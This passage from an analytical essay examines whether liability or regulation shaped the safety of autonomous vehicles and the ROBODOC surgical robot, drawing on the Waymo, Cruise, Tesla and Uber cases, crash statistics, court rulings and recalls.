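| Zoox, Las Vegas | July 2026 | September 2025, free public rides | 10 | Machine |

The figures don't measure quite the same thing in each row. For example, Cruise still needed individual permits after April 2018, and Audi's system was a demonstration, while Zoox's was carrying passengers. Permission came first in four cases, usually by years. In the other two, a technical standard written for human drivers held the machine back, rather than doubt about who would pay for a crash.

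### What Washington is still deciding

Congress has tried before to pass a national law on driverless cars. In September 2017 the House passed a bill that would have raised the yearly limit on exempted vehicles from 2,500 to as many as 100,000, but the Senate never voted on its version. In August 2026, Jenkins reported that states were still writing the rules without federal regulations. The transport bill introduced in the House that May would authorise $580 billion over five years for roads, transit and railways, according to NACo (2026), an association of American counties. In mid-November, Wilson (2026) reported in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* that campaigners were still pressing Democrats for a better bill. Companies that want a national law to replace the states' rules therefore have no date to plan around.

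NHTSA can do a good deal without Congress. It has proposed changes to six standards that assume manual controls, IT之家 reports, and one proposal would let a car show a turquoise light when it is driving itself. None of these changes deals with how well the car drives, and a car could meet every existing equipment standard and still speed past a school. In September 2026, a petitioner asked the agency to investigate whether Tesla's robotaxis, including the Cybercab, break the speed limit near schools, and supplied three videos. The agency opened a file, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026).

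A separate rulemaking is meant to fill that gap. According to its Office of Management and Budget entry, NHTSA would first ask the public how to assess automated driving, then identify skills it can check with objective, repeatable tests. It has already tried out junction scenarios at a test site with several developers it hasn't named. Morrison told Bloomberg that he wanted a manufacturer to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complied. Claims Journal reports that officials hope to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

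In Dawid and Muehlheusser's model, a company hurries to improve its car when it knows exactly how safe the car must be to escape liability. A federal driving test would set a safety level but wouldn't guarantee that escape, because under the federal car safety law, meeting a standard doesn't by itself protect a manufacturer from an injury claim. Unless Congress or the courts decide otherwise, a company whose car passed every test in 2029 could still lose a jury trial.

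## Do firms that answer for crashes build safer cars?

Anyone hurt by a Waymo taxi can sue one company, because nobody was driving. Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that stopped carrying passengers in October 2023, had no driver to blame either. After a crash on Autopilot, Tesla holds that the person in the driver's seat was responsible. If having to pay for crashes makes firms careful, Waymo and Cruise should have taken similar care, and both should have taken more than Tesla.

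### Why Waymo gave up on the human driver

While it was still part of Google, Waymo was developing something close to Autopilot. In 2013 it lent employees cars that drove themselves on freeways, on condition that they kept watching the road, and it filmed them. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that the cameras had recorded people putting on make-up, fiddling with their phones and in one case falling asleep, in cars doing up to 56 miles an hour. Krafcik said it was hard for them to take over because they had lost track of what was happening around them. Within days of the employee falling asleep, the company decided to work only on cars that would never need a human to take over.

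Krafcik gave safety as the reason for the decision, which weakened Waymo's legal position. A firm that wanted to pay as little as possible would have kept a person at the wheel for juries to blame. Waymo's liability therefore resulted mostly from its design choice and can hardly have motivated it. Liability may still have influenced what Waymo did afterwards, since the company knew it would have to pay for its software's mistakes.

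Waymo writes a safety case for its cars, which is an argument, backed by test results, that a system is safe enough to run without a human driver. Its stated goal is the "absence of unreasonable risk". It sorts the possible hazards, sets a pass mark for each, and checks every new version of the hardware or software against those marks before release. One benchmark is an imaginary driver who is never impaired and always watches the danger, which is a higher bar than the average motorist. In another study, Waymo's engineers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the cars with a simulated Waymo. It avoided every crash when it replaced the car that had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other car.

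Waymo sets the pass marks itself, so a safety case is only as demanding as the company chooses to make it. Waymo does put this kind of reasoning in writing, though Marchant and Bazzi thought companies would be afraid to.

### 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, or about 182 instead of 1,023. For crashes in which someone was seriously hurt or killed, the reduction was 95%.

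Waymo's crash count comes from reports that federal rules require it to file. For the human crash rate, Waymo starts with police records of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It counts the vehicles involved rather than the crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100, which is the right comparison for a single driverless car. Waymo also raises the human rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that the federal regulator estimates police never hear about. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

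The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, did its own count of crashes over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers read each crash report and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which reduced the driverless industry's crashes from 736 to 159. They found that Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer with injuries. The injury figure is almost the same as Waymo's own.

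| City | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human injury crashes per million miles | Difference, according to Waymo | Difference in all police-reportable crashes, according to IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% fewer | 4% more (small sample) |

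The last two columns measure different things over different periods, but the San Francisco figures still show why quoting any one percentage can mislead. Waymo's rate barely changes from city to city while the human rate more than triples, so a good part of the 90% reflects how people drive in San Francisco or how often they report crashes.

The comparison is also limited to surface streets, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that freeways account for 22% of the crashes that human drivers report to the police. The same article pointed out that driverless cars often travel empty, so there is nobody inside to get hurt. Waymo concedes that this accounts for part of the benefit, but an airbag goes off whether or not the seats are occupied, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also down 82%. None of Waymo's cities gets much snow, and its cars haven't driven far enough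 to support a statistical conclusion about deaths alone.

Insurance claims are the closest measure of what liability costs a company. A study of 25 million miles, carried out with the reinsurer Swiss Re, found that Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with only the newest human-driven cars, which have better safety equipment.

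These are good results, but they compare Waymo with human drivers. Showing that liability made its cars safer would require a comparison with a Waymo that nobody could sue. Compensation was also probably not the main incentive. If each of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo avoided would have cost it $100,000, it saved $84 million over several years. In February 2026 alone, it raised $16 billion from investors for a business that would end if the public or the regulators lost confidence in the cars.

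### Mistakes that nobody could sue over

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in 2025. It paused the service in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, and in June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen such incidents, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. For a driverless car, a recall usually means a software update rather than a trip to the garage. At the end of July, Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* that Waymo had updated its software to handle closures better and was about to resume freeway service.

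On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. The ban will last until the company proves that it has fixed the problem, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets, which California had no power to require.

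Eight days later, Waymo filed two more recalls. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned places where a person is directing traffic by hand (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). They covered all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* gives a lower count of 3,871 and adds that Waymo was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem.

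In a similar case, the Austin school district recorded at least 25 occasions in the 2025–26 school year when a Waymo passed a school bus stopped with its lights flashing, Changing Lanes reports. Waymo issued a software fix in December 2025, but the violations continued into January, and another occurred in March.

Waymo says that the Route 101 incidents caused no collision and no injury. So nobody had anything to sue for, and liability gave the company no direct reason to fix the fault except fear of a worse outcome next time. But road workers in those closures were still at risk, and the DMV could act on the risk alone, within a week, because it controlled the permit. Waymo had made a repair between May and July, under the threat of both lawsuits and regulators, but it evidently didn't work. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that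 the DMV gave the failed repair as a reason for the ban.

Driverless cars that block the road cause a similar kind of harm. Waymo's cars snarled traffic in San Francisco on 4 July 2026 and malfunctioned during power cuts. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that the city's mayor, until then an enthusiast, backed a bill in Congress on how such cars behave around emergency crews. If a stalled taxi delays an ambulance, the patient's family would have to prove that the delay changed the outcome, and few could. California will instead fine companies whose cars obstruct first responders for more than 30 minutes, under a rule reported in October in *California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles Block First Responders* (Moon, 2026).

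### Cruise had the same exposure

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side collision, for which it was programmed to pull over out of traffic. The car dragged the woman, who was underneath it, about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour before it stopped again.

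Pulling over after a minor collision is a sensible safety feature, but the engineers had apparently not considered that someone might be trapped. Other developers might have made the same mistake, but Cruise's behaviour the next day set it apart. Staff met officials from the DMV and other agencies. More than a hundred employees already knew about the dragging, according to a report Cruise later commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, yet nobody mentioned it at the meetings. Staff played a video and expected the officials to notice for themselves, but a poor internet connection seems to have kept some officials from seeing the end. The DMV said Cruise showed it only the first stop and that it learned of the rest from another agency.

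The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and two days later the company stopped its driverless service across the country. Its chief executive resigned in November. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials, but did not find that anyone had set out to deceive the regulators. A year later, though, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash.

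Cruise's settlements and fines came to less than $15 million, a small sum for a company that had lost more than $10 billion. Changing Lanes puts the settlement with the injured woman at $8 million to $12 million and the fine from the Public Utilities Commission at $112,500. The federal safety regulator fined Cruise $1.5 million, and Cruise paid $500,000 to settle with prosecutors. The suspended permit cost far more, because Cruise had no driverless service to sell while General Motors kept paying Cruise's engineers. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition.

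Waymo and Cruise had answered to the same two state agencies and the same juries, and had won permission to sell rides across San Francisco on the same day. Neither could blame a driver. If exposure to lawsuits determined how a firm behaves, it's hard to see why one of them would conceal the worst part of a crash, though Waymo hasn't had to explain a crash quite like that one. A defender of liability might reply that Cruise's car could have been just as safe as Waymo's and only its dealings with officials were worse. The crash data can't settle this. IIHS identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise cars, but couldn't calculate a crash rate because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

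### When the human takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in a 2016 paper that when an automated system fails, the blame falls on the nearest operator, who may have had very little control, and the technology keeps its reputation. She calls the operator a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash so that the people inside don't take the full force. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that height, stalled the aircraft. Much of the discussion afterwards was about their errors.

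Google's sleepy employees show how a driver ends up in this position. The better the system works, the less the driver has to do, and the worse the driver will be at catching its rare mistakes. Holding that driver responsible, as Tesla does, fits what driver assistance is meant to be, but Tesla sold its systems under names like Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, which suggest that the car drives itself.

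A firm known for accepting responsibility may be accepting less than it seems to. In 2022 the motoring press reported that Mercedes would take legal responsibility while Drive Pilot was on. The engineer Phil Koopman later argued that Mercedes had only promised to answer for defects in its product, which the law already required. Changing Lanes, which had praised the company, reread the American subscription contract and found that the driver must stay ready to take over, the customer's insurance pays first, and the customer gives up the right to join a class action.

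Contracts like these bind the buyer. They don't bind a person standing beside the road, who has signed nothing.

### A verdict of $243 million

In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and killed Naibel Benavides, 22, who was beside a parked car with her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. At the trial in Miami, Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, and that he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. The plaintiffs answered that Tesla had let Autopilot run on a road it wasn't designed for and had done too little to make sure drivers were paying attention.

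On 1 August 2025 the jury held Tesla 33% responsible. The driver absorbed most of the blame, as Elish would have expected, but that protected Tesla surprisingly little. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation, plus the punitive damages, came to about $243 million.

Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer a few months earlier. If it had foreseen a verdict of this size, refusing would have made financial sense only if it put its chance of losing below about one in four. That estimate wouldn't have been absurd, since Tesla had won both Autopilot cases that went to juries in California in 2023.

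Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict on 19 February 2026, and the case went to a federal appeals court. 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla on 9 July. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage innovation that benefits society, and asked the court to throw out the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, as they say Florida law requires. If the court based that limit on Tesla's own share of the compensation, the punitive damages would fall from $200 million to about $128 million. A Florida bill to restrict such damages against makers of driver-assistance systems had stalled in committee in March.

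Since then Tesla has avoided juries. In June 2026 it settled a case over a 2023 crash in Arizona that involved Full Self-Driving and killed a pedestrian (Chen, 2026, *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Fatal Pedestrian Crash Involving Full Self-Driving*). In September it settled with the family of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, whose Model S had hit a stationary fire engine in California at about 70 miles an hour. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* reports that the judge had already ruled that the name Autopilot was "plausibly misleading" and that the family could sue over Elon Musk's claims about it. The settlement terms are secret. 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) puts the outstanding claims against Tesla over Autopilot and Full Self-Driving at up to $14.5 billion.

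The settlements compensate the families and may well cost Tesla a lot. But because the cases settled, no jury heard the evidence about what Musk had promised, and other makers learned nothing about what would make them liable.

### What Tesla changed

Tesla's main changes to the naming and driver monitoring of its driver assistance did not follow its legal defeats. If lawsuits make products safer, the system should have changed after those defeats.

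| Date | Change | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Autopilot locks out drivers who keep ignoring warnings | A driver had died in Florida in May, and the federal safety regulator was investigating |
| May 2021 | A camera inside the car begins checking whether the driver is paying attention | Federal crash investigators had been asking for better monitoring since 2017 |
| December 2023 | Recall of about two million cars, with more prominent warnings and a suspension for repeated misuse | The safety regulator had spent two years investigating Autopilot crashes |
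| Spring 2024 | "Full Self-Driving Beta" becomes "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" | California's DMV had accused Tesla of misleading advertising in 2022, and the case was still open |
| January–February 2026 | Tesla stops offering Autopilot on new cars in the US and Canada, and drops the name from its marketing in California | A judge in the DMV case had found the marketing deceptive, and Tesla risked a 30-day suspension of its licence to sell cars in the state |

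Regulators deserve the most credit for the 2023 recall, which Tesla agreed to while disputing NHTSA's analysis. But the recall may not have achieved much. By April 2024 NHTSA knew of 20 crashes in cars that had received the recall's software update, and it opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy worked. California's DMV deserves much of the credit for Tesla dropping the Autopilot name in the state. In February 2026 the DMV confirmed that Tesla had complied and would keep its licence.

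Tesla also had a commercial motive. A new buyer who wanted the car to steer itself now had to subscribe to Full Self-Driving, and Musk's November 2025 pay deal rewarded him for reaching ten million subscriptions. That would explain why Tesla withdrew the product even though the DMV had objected only to its advertising.

It's difficult to find any effect of the Miami verdict on Tesla's design. The jury had heard that Tesla did too little to keep drivers watching the road. Four months after the verdict, Musk said that the latest version of Full Self-Driving would let drivers text in some traffic conditions. Earlier lawsuits may have had an influence that Tesla never acknowledged, and the ruling about Autopilot's name in the Mendoza case came seven months before the DMV's judge reached a similar view. But none of Tesla's main changes was clearly a response to a verdict rather than to pressure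 from a regulator.

### Other reasons why the firms differ

Access to money doesn't distinguish Waymo, Cruise and Tesla very well. Alphabet and later outside investors covered Waymo's losses for years, but General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, and Tesla was worth more than any other carmaker.

Waymo's cars carry laser scanners and radar as well as cameras, while Tesla relies on cameras, partly because it has to sell its cars at a price ordinary buyers will pay. A laser scanner can detect a stationary fire engine in the dark. But Cruise's cars had laser scanners too, and the software in one of them still didn't recognize that a woman was under the car.

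Where the cars operate probably matters a good deal. Waymo picks its cities, maps them, and adds new districts when it thinks its cars can handle them. A Tesla owner can turn on driver assistance almost anywhere. That difference alone makes the two firms' crash rates close to useless for comparison, and a Tesla also has a human ready to intervene.

Tesla's own robotaxis offer a better test, because Tesla has no customer at the wheel to blame. Tesla let Autopilot run almost everywhere, but it became much more cautious once it was the operator, starting the robotaxis in one part of Austin with an employee on board. This is the best evidence among the three firms that liability changes behaviour, but another explanation fits equally well. A car with no driver has nobody to catch its errors, so Tesla would have needed the employee under any law.

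It is also unclear how safe Tesla's robotaxis are. Changing Lanes counted 15 reported crashes in about 800,000 miles up to mid-March 2026, roughly four times Tesla's figure for minor collisions by human drivers. But driverless companies have to report scrapes that most people never would. If only 22% of the 15 were serious enough to be reported to the police, the share that IIHS found across the industry, the rate would be one in about 240,000 miles, about the same as Tesla's figure for humans. The real share is probably higher, because the federal government raised the reporting threshold in 2025. Tesla could help resolve this by disclosing its crash descriptions, as Waymo does, but it redacts them as confidential business information.

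Management is the most likely reason for the gap between Waymo and Cruise, since so much else was the same. It's also the least satisfying explanation, because it comes close to saying only that different people ran the two firms. Cruise was expanding quickly, and the DMV had already made it halve its San Francisco fleet in August 2023 after a collision with a fire engine. A firm in a hurry to grow may see officials as an obstacle, regardless of the damages it expects to pay.

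Tesla and Waymo face different permit rules, and the effects of those rules are easy to confuse with the effects of liability. California requires a company to get permission before it runs a car with no driver, and it can withdraw that permission, as it has done with both Cruise and Waymo. It requires no permission for driver assistance, however much of the driving the system does, so a Tesla owner in San Francisco can use Full Self-Driving on the freeway from which the state has banned Waymo. By keeping a human in charge, Tesla avoided the permits as well as much of the blame for crashes.

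## What happened when developers moved: Uber and ROBODOC

In December 2016, Uber began running self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without California's testing permit, which 20 other companies held. It argued that the cars didn't count as autonomous because a person sat in the driver's seat and supervised them the whole time. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles disagreed. After a week of talks, it announced that it would revoke the registrations of all 16 cars, according to VOA's *Uber Moves Self-Driving Cars From California to Arizona* (2016). It also invited Uber to apply for the permit, but Uber declined.

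The permit cost $150. A company also had to train its test drivers, show that it could pay $5 million in damages, and report its crashes and the occasions when a driver had to take over. The fee can't have deterred Uber, but the reporting requirement might have, since the reports would have let outsiders compare Uber with its rivals. Uber's only stated objection was that the rule didn't apply to it.

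There was some legal uncertainty at the start of that week, because the definition of an autonomous vehicle was open to argument, but it was resolved by the end. Uber then left California, where the rule was now clear and fairly light, so its move is poor evidence that firms flee uncertainty. The dispute with California may also not have been the only reason for the move. Kokalitcheva (2016), in *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Are Headed to This State*, noted that Uber already had a research partnership with the University of Arizona, and that its spokesman wouldn't say whether the dispute had prompted the move. Arizona's Governor Ducey had courted the company on social media during the dispute, and he called California's rules "over-regulation".

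Uber changed its mind within three months and obtained the permit in March 2017. It brought a few cars back to San Francisco, but much of its testing stayed in Arizona.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's Volvos hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. NTSB investigators used the car's data to reconstruct how the software had classified her.

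| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
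| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors worked, but the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, and her earlier positions would have shown where she was going, but the software kept starting again from a single point. It never classified her as a pedestrian. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane, which she wasn't doing.

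The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily, so they had programmed a one-second pause in which the car checked the hazard and the human operator was supposed to react. The car gave no warning when the pause began. After the pause, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash entirely, and otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually. The car was still traveling at 39 mph when it hit her.

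The pause probably mattered a good deal. Based on the braking that police thought possible on that road, the car needed about 70 feet to stop when the pause began, and it had about 70 feet left. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so if the car had braked then, it might still have hit her, but much more slowly.

Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking might have prevented the crash, but Uber had set them to switch off whenever its system was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with those systems working and varied how Herzberg moved. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 runs.

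That left the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. Uber had earlier put two people in each car but then removed the second. It could have used video of its operators to check whether they watched the road, but it rarely did.

Marchant and Bazzi thought a human driver would probably have hit Herzberg too, because they believed the road was unlit. The NTSB found that street lights lit the road, and that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid her or at least reduce the impact. So the crash is a poor example for Marchant and Bazzi's argument about which standard a car should have to meet.

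### Who took the blame

The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an "inadequate safety culture". The company lacked, for example, people with a background in safety management. The board also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

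In March 2019 a county attorney in Arizona found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. She had certainly neglected her job, but other people had decided to take the second person out of the car and switch off the Volvo's automatic braking. Of everyone whose decisions contributed to the death, she had the least say in the design and was the only one to face a criminal court. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes this well.

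Legal action did little to bring out the facts. Herzberg's husband and daughter settled with Uber within two weeks, long before anyone could have demanded its documents. The public learned about the software from the NTSB, which does not determine liability. American law forbids the use of an NTSB report as evidence in a suit for damages over the accident it covers.

Uber did change its software, which now keeps an object's earlier positions when it reclassifies the object, and brakes as hard as allowed even when that can only soften a crash. Uber also made Volvo's safety systems available again during tests, restored the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. These changes address the faults in the crash almost one for one, and the board judged that they reduced the risk. It is hard to say what prompted them. The threat of a verdict was gone by then, but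 Uber still faced a federal investigation and needed permission to drive again.

Uber never rebuilt its programme to its earlier scale. Ducey, who had welcomed the cars, suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. Uber closed its Arizona operation in May 2018 and resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December with a few cars. Two years later it handed the whole division to Aurora, which later ran driverless trucks in Texas, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal.

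### Whether the move caused the crash

Uber refused to get a permit to test its self-driving cars in California and moved them to Arizona, which didn't require one. Fifteen months later, one of its test cars killed a pedestrian there. This sequence alone doesn't show that Arizona's loose rules caused the death, though critics said at the time that they did.

But California's permit rules wouldn't obviously have caught any of the faults. The state required a trained test driver, and Vasquez was trained. The NTSB ruled out her experience and her knowledge of the system as factors. California allowed testing with one person in the car, and nobody at its Department of Motor Vehicles inspected how an applicant's software tracked objects or what it did in the last second before a collision. Uber held a California permit on the night of the crash, and this evidently hadn't changed how the company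 managed safety.

The other reason for doubt is that Waymo was testing a few miles away in Chandler under the same executive order, some of the time with nobody at the wheel, and had no such crash. Years earlier, it had stopped relying on human monitors, who could get bored. The two firms behaved very differently under the same permissive rules, which suggests that each firm's own practices mattered more than the state's rules.

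Still, the board reasonably recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for dealing with inattentive operators and preventing crashes, and have experts review it before issuing a permit. An expert reviewing Uber's plan would surely have asked why one person was now doing the work of two. But that permit would have been much more demanding than the one Uber refused. The crash is therefore an argument for better prior approval, but only a weak argument that Uber would have been safer in San Francisco.

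By November 2019, 20 months after the crash, Arizona had still not set up an approval process. Other states did learn detailed lessons from the crash, but thanks to a federal agency that could make Uber hand over its data.

### A surgical robot that went to Germany

ROBODOC was a surgical robot for hip replacements. In this operation, a surgeon removes the ball at the top of the thigh bone, hollows out the shaft and drives in a metal stem with an artificial ball on it. Surgeons normally hollow out the bone by hand with rasps, but ROBODOC used a computer-controlled cutter on an industrial robot arm. Its developers hoped that a more exact cavity would help the bone grow onto the stem and make the implant last longer.

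*Robodoc* (Caetano da Rosa, 2007) describes the procedure. Surgeons first fixed metal pins in the patient's thigh bone and took a CT scan. On a separate computer, the surgeon chose an implant and decided where it should sit. In the operating theatre, the surgeon opened the hip by hand. The robot then located the pins, matched the bone to the scan and milled the cavity for the implant in about 20 minutes. It cut on its own, while the surgeon watched on a screen and could stop it.

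Integrated Surgical Systems, a small Californian company, made ROBODOC. It tried the robot on 26 dogs in 1991 and on ten people in 1992, then ran a randomised trial at three American hospitals until 1994. This wasn't enough for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must permit a medical device before anyone can sell it in the United States. German law did not require such a device to pass clinical trials first. A hospital in Frankfurt, the Berufsgenossenschaftliche Unfallklinik, signed a contract in May 1994. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing organisation, certified the robot that year, and the hospital began using it.

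The company broke no rule by doing this. Integrated Surgical Systems explained in its annual report to investors, *Form 10-KSB* (2001), that American law lets a maker export a device the FDA hasn't approved if a European Union member state has approved it. The law was also clear in both countries. The company had enough evidence to meet Germany's requirements but not the FDA's.

German surgeons used the robot for about 10,000 hip operations between 1994 and 2004, including 4,931 at the Frankfurt hospital. Caetano da Rosa reports that 60 German hospitals bought one, for over a million marks each, but the maker counted only 27 in Germany in May 2001. CASPAR, a German competitor, was in another 33 hospitals there, so the figure of 60 may cover both machines.

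### Limps and dislocations

The most worrying evidence comes from a German trial, published in 2003, in which Matthias Honl and colleagues randomly assigned 154 patients to hip replacement with the robot or by hand. According to *Comparison of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures Between Robotic-Assisted and Manual Total Hip Arthroplasty*, a review of such trials, 18% of the robot patients later dislocated the new hip, compared with 4% of those treated by hand. Surgeons had to operate again on 15% of the robot patients and 3% of the others.

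Those percentages leave out the operations in which the robot failed. Another review, *Evidence for robots*, reports that the system broke down in 18% of attempts and the surgeon finished by hand. That is about 13 of the 74 patients assigned to the robot, and the published comparison covers the remaining 61.

Honl and his colleagues blamed muscle damage for the dislocations. During the repeat operations they found torn tendons in the gluteus medius, a muscle that steadies the hip in walking. A patient who loses the use of it limps badly. The robot needed a larger opening than a surgeon did, and it followed its programmed path without sensing what lay in the way. Erna-Maria Götz chose the robot after seeing it on a television health programme. Her operation in June 1997 left her with wasted muscles and cut the distance she could walk by 80%.

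The American trials were more favourable. According to the company's summary for the FDA, patients' hip scores, which combine pain, movement and walking, were equivalent whether surgeons used the robot or worked by hand. The surgical route may partly explain why the robot did more harm in Honl's trial. *Clinical, functional, and radiological outcomes of robotic assisted versus conventional total hip* reports that surgeons in the first American trial reached the hip from behind, while Honl's came in from the front and side, where the gluteus medius is closer to the cutter. Some studies found that the robot placed the implant more accurately, according to *Current concepts in robotic total hip arthroplasty*, but patients don't seem to have walked any better as a result.

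In 2003 Germany's health insurers asked their medical advisory service, MDS, to settle the matter. MDS's *Tätigkeitsbericht*, its activity report for 2003 and 2004, says that only two randomised trials were available after ten years of use. The better one found more complications, longer operations, more blood loss and no functional benefit after two years with the robot, while the weaker one found similar results with or without it. MDS concluded that the robot was still at the stage of clinical testing.

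MDS also examined 44 patients' complaints of bad treatment. Schräder (2005), in *Konsequenzen des Evidenzberichts und der Einzelfallbewertung der Methode Robodoc®*, reports that the complaints covered the usual range of complications after a hip replacement, with none specific to the robot. The robot could still have been at fault, because even if it made an ordinary complication four times as common, each injured patient would look like an ordinary case. But the lack of a robot-specific complication made the injuries very hard to sue over.

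### Patients in two countries' courts

By 2007 about 200 German cases were pending. Some hospitals had settled, but no court had found against anyone, according to Caetano da Rosa. The patients had to prove that a serious error in treatment had caused their injury. Honl's trial had been in print for four years, but the patients' main lawyer told her that the regional court in Frankfurt still considered a higher risk unproven because no scientific article had shown one.

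Patients also tried to sue the maker in its home country. In December 2004, American and German lawyers filed a claim in California, accusing the company of using Germans as test subjects for a robot it couldn't sell to Americans. The court declined to hear the claim and never considered whether the robot was defective. It said German courts should decide the case because German doctors had operated on German patients in German hospitals.

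Integrated Surgical Systems therefore avoided more legal constraints by moving abroad than Uber did by moving to Arizona. Uber avoided only a permit requirement, and it still settled with Herzberg's family. Moving abroad freed Integrated Surgical Systems from the FDA's requirements and, as it turned out, from U.S. courts as well. In 2001, after more than 10,000 operations worldwide, the company reported that it had never faced a product liability claim, though it carried $10 million of insurance against one.

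In June 2006, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided the first German case to reach a final ruling (Bundesgerichtshof, *Urteil VI ZR 323/04*, 2006). In September 1995, surgeons in Frankfurt had used ROBODOC on a woman in a five-and-a-half-hour operation. The implant fitted exactly, but the operation damaged a nerve and impaired her leg and foot. She sued the hospital, its director and the surgeon.

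The court held that using the robot wasn't an error in itself. Doctors may try a new method if they have responsibly weighed its likely benefits and dangers against those of the standard one. But they must tell the patient unmistakably that the new method may carry risks nobody yet knows about, so that the patient can choose between known and unknown dangers. The court found the Frankfurt doctors' explanation inadequate because they hadn't said this.

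The patient still lost her case. Her doctors had warned her about nerve damage, although they were describing the ordinary operation. Because she had accepted that risk and nerve damage was the harm she suffered, the court ruled that the missing warning made no difference.

The ruling gave doctors a clear duty in future cases, and a certificate for the device doesn't release them from it. *Haftung bei Neulandmethode* (2022) discusses a later case in which the same court held that a treatment can count as new even if the device carries Europe's CE safety mark. But the ruling came 11 years after the operation, when German hospitals had already stopped using the robot. The duty also falls on the doctor who explains the operation, so it gives the engineer no reason to build a cutter that spares the muscle.

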